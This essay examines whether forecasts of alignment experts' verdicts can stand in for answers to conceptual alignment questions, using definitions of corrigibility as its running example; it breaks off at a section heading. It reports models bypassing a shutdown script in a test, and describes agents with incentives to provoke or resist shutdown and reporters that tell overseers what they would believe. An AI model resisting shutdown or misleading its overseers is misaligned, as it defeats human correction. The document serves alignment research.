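# Predicting alignment experts' judgments as a surrogate answer to conceptual alignment questions

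## Conceptual alignment questions and the predictor that would be asked about them

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to keep the systems correctable when they don't. Much of this research is experimental and some is mathematical, but part of it deals with conceptual alignment questions, which are questions about whether an idea, definition or argument is right that no available experiment or proof settles.

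Forecasting offers an indirect way to approach conceptual alignment questions. Here, a predictor is a system that takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true, without pursuing goals of its own. One could ask it whether a particular panel of alignment researchers would judge a proposed definition adequate, rather than whether the definition is adequate. Someone could then check the forecast by convening the panel and asking. A forecast used this way is a surrogate answer to the original question. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure on alignment questions, so the evidence comes from its parts and from close precedents.

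### Experiment, proof and neither

Shutdown helps illustrate what makes a question conceptual, because researchers have studied it with experiments, theorems and plain argument.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes in some detail a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether thirteen leading language models obey a shutdown notice. The researchers gave each model a list of maths problems and told it partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a script that deactivated it. The three most capable models bypassed the shutdown and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. People can disagree about what these results imply for more dangerous situations (Thorstad thinks not much), but anyone who doubts what the models did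 can rerun the test.

Other questions can be settled by proof, at least for anyone who accepts the proof's assumptions. One example is whether an agent with a given set of priorities meets a given list of shutdown conditions. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) answers this for an agent with five ranked priorities: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. The agent plays a game in which it may act at once, wait for approval or switch itself off. Nayebi weights the priorities so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety, and proves that every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch working and says only true things. A further theorem bounds the chance of a violation over many rounds when the priorities are learned imperfectly.

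Someone might also ask whether Nayebi's conditions are the right ones. An agent that waits for approval at every opportunity satisfies them, but it may not be what people wanted when they asked for a correctable machine. More experiments could reveal an agent that meets every condition and still does something everyone dislikes, and more theorems could show which conditions conflict. Somebody would still have to judge whether the disliked behaviour counts against the definition.

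An AI system is corrigible if its overseers can correct, retrain or shut it down without resistance. "Is this definition of corrigibility adequate?" is a conceptual alignment question, and its history makes it a convenient running example.

### Five conditions and their critics

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, drew up the conditions for a simplified case, an agent with a shutdown button. They are conditions on the agent's utility function, the numerical score that the agent maximises:

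1. It gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring a press about.
4. It gives the agent reason to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises its ordinary goal.

Nayebi treats this list as the definition of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues offered its five items as a minimum, and wrote that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves. In their broader description, a corrigible agent also does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them.

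They then looked for a utility function that met the list and did not find one. In their toy model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers supply an ordinary utility function N, which may be flawed, and a function S that rewards shutting down. The obvious combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. But if shutting down scores too low, the agent gains by preventing the press, and if it scores too high, the agent gains by provoking one, perhaps by deliberately doing harm so that the programmers press the button.

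Utility indifference, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, tries to balance the two cases. For each first action *a*, it adds to S a correction

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a],

where E stands for expected value. The case with a press is then worth exactly as much to the agent as the case without one, so the agent will pay nothing to shift the odds. It also does shut down when somebody presses the button, because the correction does not depend on its second action.

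According to the paper, this fails in two ways. For example, the agent might be writing control software for construction machinery, where making the machines obey shutdown commands takes a little extra work. If it skips the work, S falls, but the correction makes up the loss. So the agent won't make even a small effort to keep the machines under control, and the fourth condition fails.

The other failure is that the agent has reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news, which breaks the third condition. Suppose N gives the agent 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5 points, but one that first builds an arm to press the button on tails expects 10. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, which earns 10 points, and the correction raises the agent's score to match when the button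 is pressed.

Those failures are mathematical, but the paper also leaves open a conceptual problem about the list itself. It is unclear how much time and effort an agent that is otherwise meant to maximise N should spend on keeping its successors obedient. The answer cannot be "at all costs", since the agent might then waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. It is also unclear what shutting down means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. The machines could stop at once, which might endanger people nearby, or the agent could spend days dismantling what it has put up. Soares and colleagues concluded that there was "some question about exactly which behaviors should be incentivized."

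Researchers still disagree about what corrigibility requires. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes building agents that want to be shut down, and argues that their incentive to manipulate people into doing it, which the third condition is meant to rule out, is not so serious a problem. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that it may not be bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a less demanding definition, under which a goal is corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels.

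The philosopher Elliott Thornley keeps the ban. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down on request, tries neither to prevent nor to cause a press of the shutdown button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. To achieve this, Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent doesn't prefer a longer life to a shorter one, so it gains nothing by resisting shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way in grid worlds, where they move from square to square collecting coins. The agents learned to choose roughly at random among the available lengths and to do close to the best possible within each.

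Thorstad objects to the loss of performance. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, enough to collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a Thornley-style agent leaves the choice to chance, however many coins the longer game would bring. Nobody disputes the coin count, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday notion. The remaining dispute is whether an agent that passes up a longer life, and the good it could do with it, is defective or behaves as a definition of corrigibility ought to require.

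In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) instead make corrigibility the model's whole goal. Its overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it, so it has no separate ordinary goal for the fifth condition to protect. In *CAST*, the essay series that first set out the idea, Harms says that training for corrigibility as one desirable property among many is likely a bad idea.

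Harms has since abandoned the formula that accompanied the proposal. It measured a person's power by subtracting a baseline, and Harms found that an agent maximising the difference would have reason to ruin the world for as many people as possible. Harms says none of the other researchers who read the work seemed to notice, though few had scrutinised the mathematics. Researchers still dispute the idea behind the formula. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms debates Jeremy Gillen, who doubts that attempting the approach would improve how a superintelligent AI behaved. Both regard such AI as an imminent extinction threat, and both have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as did three of the 2015 paper's four authors. Experiments had not helped settle the dispute by October 2025, when Harms told the interviewer Wilbin that essentially none had been done.

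### Checking work that has no test

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith gives a general reason why disputes like these drag on. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research tries to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, experiments constrain the work, or people can check it with the dependable methods of mathematics. With conceptual research, people think and argue about the work but never see the answer, or at least not before they have to judge it. Philosophy and futurism are the standard cases. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include early proposals for supervising AI systems through debate and attempts to formalise what an agent is.

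The classification doesn't depend on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because researchers could test it using predictions and formal methods. Work can also change category, as some old speculations about deceptive AI did once models were capable enough to experiment on.

Carlsmith cites the historical record as evidence that conceptual work is harder to judge. Sciences with experiments or proofs have made clear progress with a lot of consensus, whereas disagreement in philosophy is wide and persistent. This is an informal reading of history, not a measurement, though the broad pattern would be hard to dispute.

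The broad contrast is hard to deny. Carlsmith adds that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers.

An alignment researcher replied to the essay that ordinary science depends on concepts just as much. Some sources give about one millisecond as the time the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, and others give about ten. Repeating the measurements would confirm both numbers. The shorter figure probably measures how long the molecules take to drift out of the gap between two nerve cells, rather than reabsorption, and suspecting this takes conceptual thought. Carlsmith answered that experimenters could plausibly test the suspicion once somebody had raised it, which keeps the case within normal science.

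That classification seems right, but the critic also made a point about checking reviews. Others can usually confirm a gap that a reviewer names, while nobody can confirm a report that nothing is missing. This applies directly to the running example, because calling a definition adequate means reporting that nothing important is missing from it.

### A predictor that separates facts from claims

The most fully described candidate for the predictor's role is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. This number is the probability that the statement is true, whereas a language model's probabilities are for which words come next.

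Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the formal version. It starts from a prior, an initial spread of probability over possible causal models of the world, and updates the prior on a fixed body of data. The result is a posterior, the probability of each statement given the data, and training pushes the predictor towards it. No training signal depends on what happens after somebody uses a prediction, which is how the design tries to avoid giving the predictor goals. (It has separate provisions for forecasts that change their own outcomes.)

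A process called contextualization first prepares the data by sorting every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a given place and time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society page which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The data record only that the claim appears on the page. The claim itself remains a hypothesis, and the predictor has to infer its probability from everything else it has learned.

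To keep the predictor from merely imitating its sources, the design requires it to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation whenever the data contain "A wrote X". A single fact can then explain what many different people say.

In the running example, the scheme would store Nayebi's theorem as a fact, assuming the proof is sound. The opinions of Soares, Thornley, Thorstad and Harms about what corrigibility should mean would be stored as communication acts. The scheme would never record as fact that a definition is adequate.

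The predictor may not be able to take "this definition is adequate" as an input, because it accepts only statements that are determinately true or false. "Red is the best color" does not qualify, and contextualization would turn it into a statement about who prefers red. Bengio and colleagues say that their accuracy argument covers only determinate claims, and that the predictor has no guarantee of reaching the truth on moral questions. "This definition is adequate" may have a similar problem, at least until someone says what the definition has to be adequate for.

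Most of this exists only as a design. The 2026 paper supplies definitions, requirements and theorems that hold under stated assumptions, but for contextualization it gives requirements without a completed algorithm. It also assumes that the predictor's grasp of "X is true" will carry over to subjects where the data contain few recorded facts, which Bengio and colleagues say still needs validation. Conceptual alignment is among the hardest cases for that assumption. Existing chatbots are not Scientist AIs, because the design rules out starting from a pretrained language model, except in experiments that might provide evidence for the approach. People can ask a chatbot the same questions, but the design's arguments for trusting the answers don't apply to it.

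### The direct question and the expert question

We can ask a predictor about the running example in two ways, with a direct question about the matter itself or with an expert question about experts' verdict on it.

| | Direct question | Expert question |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "These five conditions are an adequate definition of corrigibility." | "Most members of this panel would judge these five conditions an adequate definition of corrigibility." |
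| What a probability of 0.7 is about | The definition | What the panel would say |
| Place in the Scientist AI scheme | At best a hypothesis that no record confirms | A communication act, which becomes a record if the panel meets |
| How to check the answer | No agreed way | Ask the panel and count |

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to separate facts from communication acts so that a user can ask what is true. They remark that a query about communication acts "would only tell us what a human would say." The expert question is such a query, so it loses this benefit, and its answer bears on the definition only as far as the panel's verdict is good evidence.

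The two probabilities can differ widely. A predictor that had detected the flaw in Harms's formula before Harms did should have given a low probability to "this formula captures corrigibility" and a high one to "the researchers who read it will not object to the subtracted term", and both answers would have been correct.

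## What an expert verdict is worth as evidence

If we can ask a predictor a question directly, asking it what experts would say seems unnecessary. For example, someone who wants to know whether five conditions adequately define corrigibility has no obvious use for the probability that a panel of experts would say they do.

### Reasons for asking about the panel

Philosophers disagree about whether some contested claims can be true or false at all. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that preparing Scientist AI's data requires taking a side in this dispute. They reply that recording who asserted what avoids the choice, because even people who deny that "torture is wrong" can be true or false agree that "agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is one or the other.

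The expert question has the same advantage. People can agree on how a vote came out even if they disagree about whether adequacy is a matter of fact or taste. So if the design's accuracy argument works, it gives us a reason to trust the answer to the expert question, but perhaps not the answer to the direct one.

Asking the question directly works better where there is plenty of evidence besides opinion. Scientist AI would weigh competing theories by how well they fit direct observations, without accepting the current consensus as ground truth. In chemistry, that could let it identify an error that most chemists make. Few observations bear on rival definitions of corrigibility, so the predictor would have much less evidence to weigh against what researchers have written.

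*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) gives another reason for the expert question. It considers what people could safely do with a predictor whose internal knowledge they can't access, and compares it to a system that forecasts what a set of cameras will show. Users can tell the predictor that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is actually there. They could still point an imaginary camera at an alignment researcher's desk, show the predictor the researcher starting a project, and ask what the camera would show a year later.

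A panel's vote can be observed directly, unlike the adequacy of a definition, so we could still ask a predictor how experts would vote even if nobody ever learned how to extract the predictor's own view. Hubinger and colleagues warn that such a predictor may end up predicting the output of other AI systems without its users realising. That could happen here if panel members let an AI draft their verdicts.

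### The human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why extracting the predictor's own view is hard. In their example, an AI guards a diamond by choosing actions that should lead to good-looking camera footage. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To forecast this footage correctly, a predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

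Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, so it reports what people should believe. The human simulator reports what people would believe if they saw the footage. They agree whenever people can tell what happened, but after a theft that fools people watching the footage, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training may even favour the simulator, because when the people labelling the examples make a mistake, the simulator copies it and scores better.

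Anyone who asks the expert question is asking for the human simulator's answer on purpose. If a definition has a flaw that the panel would overlook, the answer will leave the flaw out, and this is the case in which a warning would be worth most. But someone who puts the direct question to a system trained on human judgments may be getting the simulator's answer too, under the wrong label. With the expert question, at least nobody is misled about what the number describes. (A simulator can also get the humans wrong: N8 Programs (2026), in *Modern LLMs Don’t Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, complains that chatbots misstate two well-known alignment researchers' views.)

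The diamond is an easier case than a definition. Christiano and colleagues picked it partly because nobody finds it philosophically puzzling whether a camera shows what is really in a room, and developers can find situations where they are sure of the answer. To train a reporter on definitions, developers would need some that everyone knows are adequate. Inadequate ones are easy to produce, since anyone can write a definition that an obviously dangerous agent satisfies.

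Bengio and colleagues have a partial remedy, a predictor that can reason through explicit statements in ordinary language and must give each one a probability. Training penalises it for plausible-sounding explanations that don't support the conclusion. They acknowledge that this can't reach beliefs the system can't put into words. So asking the system directly might get an honest answer, but developers could not yet count on it.

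### From a verdict to the definition

A panel's endorsement of a definition is stronger evidence if the panel seldom endorses bad ones. As a made-up example, suppose that before hearing from anyone, we give a definition a 0.2 probability of being adequate, and that the panel endorses 80% of adequate definitions and 30% of inadequate ones.

Out of 100 such definitions, 20 are adequate. The panel endorses 16 of these and 24 of the 80 inadequate ones, for a total of 40. An actual endorsement therefore raises the probability that a definition is adequate from 0.2 to 16/40, or 0.4. The panel rejects the other 60 definitions, of which 4 are adequate, so a rejection lowers the probability to about 0.07.

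A forecast is worth less than the verdict because the panel might still go the other way. If a predictor gives a 70% chance of endorsement, we average the two results:

0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.30.

The forecast raises our probability only halfway from 0.2 to 0.4. A forecast of 40% would not have changed it, because the panel endorses 40% of these definitions anyway. No forecast, however confident, can raise it above 0.4.

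This calculation treats the forecast as calibrated, meaning that the panel endorses about 70% of the definitions that get a 70% forecast. It also assumes that the forecast bears on adequacy only through the verdict. In symbols,

P(adequate | verdict, forecast) = P(adequate | verdict).

The assumption would hold for someone who heard the panel's result over a bad phone line and is 70% sure it was a yes, because that person's guess adds no evidence once we see the official result.

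Most forecasters aren't in that position. One might know only that the panel admires the author. Suppose that, among definitions by admired authors, the panel endorses 90% of the adequate ones and 65% of the inadequate ones. Then the chance of endorsement is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.65, which is again 0.70. If admired authors are right no more often than others, this forecast is no evidence that the definition is adequate, and our probability that it is should stay at 0.2.

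Another forecaster might have examined the definition and concluded that it is 80% likely to be adequate. At the panel's usual rates, the chance of endorsement is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is also 0.70. If we trust the examination, we should raise our probability that the definition is adequate to 0.8, far higher than the panel's endorsement could have justified.

| What the forecaster went on | Probability of adequacy after a 70% forecast | Probability if the panel then endorses |
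|---|---|---|
| The result, heard over a bad line | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The author's reputation with the panel | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| An examination of the definition | 0.80 | 0.91 |

All three forecasters can be perfectly calibrated, so comparing their 70% forecasts with the panel's votes would not distinguish them. A predictor like Scientist AI would presumably use every kind of information at once, and a user who sees only the final number can't know which row applies. If the number rests mostly on the predictor's own examination, asking it the question directly would have been a simpler way to learn the result.

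### Knowing more and reasoning better

The panel's rates, 80% and 30%, did most of the work in that example. To ask where real rates would come from is to ask how far one should defer to the panel, and philosophers have studied deference in some detail. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with complete deference to a weather forecaster. If the forecaster gives rain a probability of 60%, so does Elga. In general, to treat an advisor as an expert is to adopt the advisor's probability for any statement H:

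P(H | the advisor's probabilities are P′) = P′(H).

Elga points out that deferring to a forecaster involves trusting both their information and their judgment in using it. A drunk forecaster may have excellent information but draw silly conclusions from it. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall 2004) similarly distinguishes an expert who knows more from one who reasons better.

An advisor with good judgment may also lack something that we know. Elga imagines having secretly seeded the clouds while the forecaster, unaware of this, puts rain at 5%. Copying the 5% would be a mistake, and so would ignoring the forecaster. Elga's solution is to use the probability that the forecaster would give after learning about the seeding. Someone who defers in this way treats the advisor as what Elga calls a guru:

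P(H | the advisor's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is whatever extra information we have.

This matters if a reader of the forecast knows of an objection the panel hasn't heard. A reader who had spotted the flaw in Harms's formula, for example, should not have adopted the opinion of researchers who hadn't. That reader needed a forecast of what the researchers would think after someone pointed out the flaw, which requires a different expert question.

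The information relevant to conceptual alignment questions is mostly public. The proposed definitions and many of the objections to them are in print. Researchers have read more of this work than outsiders have, which gives outsiders a reason to defer, but a patient outsider could catch up. An outsider who defers to a panel of researchers would therefore be relying mainly on the panel's judgment, rather than on its knowledge of the literature.

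We normally assess people's judgment by their track record. A weather forecaster, for example, gets a result every day. Conceptual questions produce hardly any results, which is a serious problem for using predicted expert verdicts as a surrogate for answers. A random audit, in which the real panel answers a few randomly chosen forecast questions, tests how accurately the predictor forecasts the panel's verdicts, but not whether the panel knows anything about a topic like corrigibility.

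So the 30% endorsement rate for inadequate definitions would be a guess in practice. If the panel endorses only 10% of inadequate definitions, its endorsement raises the probability that a definition is adequate from 0.2 to 0.67. If it endorses 60% of them, the probability rises only to 0.25, and at 80% it stays at 0.2. Two people who agree on the forecast of the panel's verdict can therefore disagree about how strongly that verdict supports the definition.

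Some conceptual questions have since become testable, and checking what researchers said about them beforehand might somewhat narrow the estimate of how accurate expert verdicts are. But these questions are not a random sample, so a panel could do well on them and badly on questions that will never become testable.

Disagreement between experts also limits how accurate their verdicts can be. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). One committee must have been wrong about each of those papers, so the average error rate was at least about one in eight. It could have been much higher, since both committees could have been wrong about papers they agreed on. Conference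 reviewers are often badly matched to their papers, so a chosen panel with more time might do better.

Elga thinks complete deference to an expert is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that the forecaster had gone crazy. Likewise, if a panel endorsed a definition under which an agent may disable its own off switch, most readers should trust the panel less rather than become more confident in the definition.

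An alignment researcher who regards the panel members as equals is in a different position. Elga defends giving an equal's conclusion the same weight as one's own. With 99 such equals, one's own careful thinking appears to get a weight of one in a hundred, and a critic could ask why anyone should bother to think instead of sending out a poll. The expert question replaces even the poll with a forecast of it. Elga argues that the view doesn't force people to give up their opinions on every controversial subject, but mentions in a footnote that the weight of many equals depends on how independently they reached their conclusions. Elga sets this complication aside, though it may matter more than anything else for a panel of alignment researchers.

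### Fifty experts with one blind spot

Averaging many people's judgments often works well. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), this is uncontroversial when the individual judgments are largely unbiased and independent. People's separate mistakes then tend to cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove an error that many experts make because they share the same training, assumptions or sources.

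Suppose each researcher endorses 80% of adequate definitions and 30% of inadequate ones, the same rates the panel had before. If fifty researchers err independently and most of them endorse a definition, its probability of being adequate rises from 0.2 to more than 0.99. A majority would endorse an inadequate definition less than once in a thousand times.

Now suppose that one in five inadequate definitions has a flaw that the researchers overlook because of their shared training. Each researcher endorses these definitions 80% of the time, as if they were sound, but endorses the other inadequate definitions only 17.5% of the time. Each still endorses 30% of inadequate definitions overall, and so is individually as reliable as before, but a majority verdict is now much weaker evidence.

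| Researchers asked | Probability of adequacy after a majority endorses, errors independent | The same, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 50 | above 0.99 | 0.56 |

With a panel of fifty researchers instead of five, a definition that wins a majority is only 0.04 more likely to be adequate. Out of 100 definitions, nearly all of the 20 adequate ones win a majority of the fifty, but so do the 16 with the hidden flaw, so the probability that a winning definition is adequate is about 20 out of 36, or 0.56. A larger panel can't improve on that. A lopsided vote doesn't help either, because forty votes to ten is typical both for a sound definition and for one whose flaw nobody can see.

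Asking one more researcher, an outsider whose mistakes are independent of the others', could help a great deal, even if this person is individually no better than they are. The probability rises from 0.56 to 0.77 if the outsider also endorses the definition, and drops to 0.26 if the outsider objects.

Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of judges. If any two of n judges have errors with correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

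n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The blind spot in the example produces a correlation of about 0.3 on inadequate definitions, so fifty researchers count as roughly three. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for panels of AI judges whose errors are equally and positively correlated.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine AI judges were when they labelled about a thousand items with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of these mistakes occurred because the judges used the label "contradiction" too readily.

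Those judges were language models, and human experts may well share fewer errors. Nobody can repeat the measurement for alignment researchers on conceptual questions, because it requires knowing the right answers. Shared errors are still a concern, because several of the researchers who shaped the debate over corrigibility have worked at the same institute. Harms and Gillen both worked there and disagree with each other, so a common background doesn't make people agree about everything. The risk is that they share mistaken assumptions that neither thinks to dispute.

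Shared error also casts doubt on the rates given to the panel as a whole in the worked example. If fifty researchers erred independently, each would have to endorse nearly half of all inadequate definitions for a majority to endorse 30% of them. For a competent panel of that size, a 30% rate makes sense mainly as the share of inadequate definitions whose flaws all the members miss.

### As AI overtakes the experts

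The expert question is most attractive if experts are the best judges available, and they no longer are on much of the work that can be checked. Kirgis and colleagues list several automatically scored research tasks on which AI agents have beaten human experts, such as speeding up the training of small language models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks like these. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on them and on open-ended tasks, which can't be checked automatically. If they are right, conceptual alignment is among the last areas where we should replace experts' opinions with an AI's.

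The evidence comes from a study by Kirgis and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan. The team took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 worth of access to a leading model. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors scored their write-ups 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had proposed much the same ideas as the authors, abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. When the team repeated one of the experiments with a different model and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

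This is good evidence that those agents could not carry out the research, though it covers only two papers and developers have released stronger models since. The graders also knew that an AI had written the text, and had already answered the questions in their own way.

The study is much weaker evidence about who is better at judging a piece of work, which is what matters for the expert question. The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts over dozens of rounds. These reviewers never recommended acceptance, which matched the experts' verdict, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly added caveats instead of acting on the verdict. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have matched the experts just as well, and the study had no good AI-written paper to test whether the AI reviewers would accept one.

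The method could not have shown that an AI's judgment was better than the experts'. When the experts' verdicts are the standard, an AI can at best match them, and it would lose marks for noticing a real flaw they had missed. If AI became better than the panel at judging definitions, no one could show it from the scores. The same problem applies to conceptual alignment questions generally.

The surrogate would then be worth less, but how much less depends on the answer to the direct question. Suppose a predictor gives a definition a 5% chance of being adequate and a 70% chance of winning the panel's endorsement. Either it has found a flaw that the panel would miss, or it has made a mistake. If it can identify the flaw, people can examine it, and if the flaw holds up, the definition is inadequate whatever the panel would have said.

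A favourable answer, such as a 95% probability of adequacy, is harder to check because it gives people no particular flaw to examine. A forecast that the panel would agree gives some reassurance, provided the panel's judgment is at least somewhat reliable. But a predictor that learned about corrigibility mainly from these researchers' writings may well have picked up their blind spots, in which case its own answer and its forecast of the panel's would agree because of those shared blind spots.

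## Turning a conceptual question into one that can be forecast and scored

A forecast of a panel's verdict can be right or wrong only if people agree beforehand on how to obtain the verdict. "Alignment researchers would judge this definition adequate" is too vague, because two people could poll different researchers, get opposite answers and both claim to have checked the forecast. The organiser needs a resolution rule that fixes who answers, what question they answer and how to count their answers.

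### A rule for the corrigibility example

For the five conditions of Soares and colleagues, the rule might be:

1. Panel: fifteen researchers, whom the organiser draws at random from a published list of people with at least two papers or essays on corrigibility. If someone declines, the next name drawn takes the place.
2. Question: "Are these five conditions adequate as a definition of corrigibility, meaning that overseers could correct, retrain or shut down any agent that met them without resistance?"
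3. Answers: "adequate", "adequate after minor changes", "inadequate" or "ill-posed".
4. Study: eight hours, with a fixed reading list that includes the main criticisms. Members may not ask an AI system for a verdict.
5. Discussion: none until every member has answered.
6. Date: 30 June 2027.
7. Counting: the result is yes if at least eight members choose one of the first two answers. "Ill-posed" counts against. If fewer than fifteen answers arrive in time, the question is void and nobody's forecast gets a score.

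Suppose a predictor gives each member, independently of the others, a 35% chance of answering "adequate", 25% for "adequate after minor changes", 20% for "inadequate" and 20% for "ill-posed" (these numbers are made up). Each member then has a 60% chance of giving one of the two favourable answers, and the chance that at least eight of the fifteen do so is 79%. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the rule at a time, using made-up estimates of how the members' answers would change.

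| Change to the rule | Assumed answers | Forecast of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% favourable | 0.79 |
| Five members instead of fifteen, majority still needed | 60% favourable | 0.68 |
| Half the list are critics of the conditions | 45% favourable | 0.35 |
| "A useful starting point" replaces "adequate as a definition" | 80% favourable | above 0.99 |
| Forty hours of study | 50% favourable | 0.50 |
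| Members confer | 40% chance that an objection wins nearly everyone over, otherwise near-unanimous approval | 0.60 |
| The panel answers a year later | 20% chance that someone first publishes a counterexample everyone accepts, otherwise no change | 0.63 |
| Only "adequate" counts as favourable | 35% favourable | 0.11 |
| Ten favourable answers needed | 60% favourable | 0.40 |
| "Ill-posed" answers don't count either way | 75% of the rest favourable | 0.96 |

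The definition is the same in every row, and in four rows (the first change and the last three) nobody's opinion changes either. A reader who sees only "0.11" or "0.96" could easily mistake it for a strong opinion about the five conditions, when the organiser has only counted the same answers differently.

Eligibility matters because researchers already disagree in known ways, for example over the ban on causing shutdown. Part of the debate takes place in essays, so an organiser who admitted only people with peer-reviewed papers would exclude some of those who have thought about this most.

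A panel can also be a single person. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity were asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave this a 9% chance, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave it 1%. The question can be scored without defining general intelligence, but the result depends on Bostrom's standards and his willingness to announce a verdict.

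The wording of the question matters at least as much. Soares and colleagues offered their list as a minimum, so a researcher could consistently call it a useful starting point and reject it as a full definition. Wording affects answers in real surveys too. More study could move the forecast in either direction, because some members might notice the gap in the fourth condition only after several hours, while others might start with an objection and find that it is wrong.

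If panel members confer, the forecaster is largely predicting whether someone will raise a persuasive objection. Conferring may improve the verdict, since everyone hears the best argument, but the fifteen members' opinions are then no longer independent. A later judgment date affects the forecast similarly, because the panel may see arguments that nobody has written yet.

"Ill-posed" needs to be a separate answer from "no" because the author of a definition should repair it if most members call it inadequate, whereas the organiser should rewrite the question if most call it ill-posed. The rule above counts a majority for "ill-posed" as a no, which could send the author looking for a flaw that no member claimed to have found.

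An organiser can avoid some of this by asking the predictor how many panel members will choose each answer, rather than asking for a single probability of yes. Readers can then apply their own threshold. They still can't undo the choice of panel, wording or study time, so anyone who publishes the forecast should publish the rule next to it.

### A score that rewards honesty

Once the panel has answered, the organiser can score the forecast, commonly with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the panel endorses the definition and 0.49 if it doesn't.

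Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of endorsement is 0.7. An honest report has an expected score of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Reporting 0.9 in order to look decisive gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Retreating to a safe 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and reports p has an expected score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it has this property. Not every reasonable-looking rule does. If the organiser used the plain difference between forecast and outcome, the honest report of 0.7 would have an expected score of 0.42 and a report of 1 would have 0.30, so the forecaster would do best by claiming certainty.

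Lehmann (2025, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*) adds that honesty is the best strategy only for people who are indifferent to risk. Someone who wants to avoid large losses may move a forecast towards 0.5. A prize for only the top few forecasters can instead encourage extreme forecasts, because they have a better chance of coming first. An AI predictor doesn't need a prize, but its developers can use a proper scoring rule to train it and compare it with others.

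### Auditing a random few

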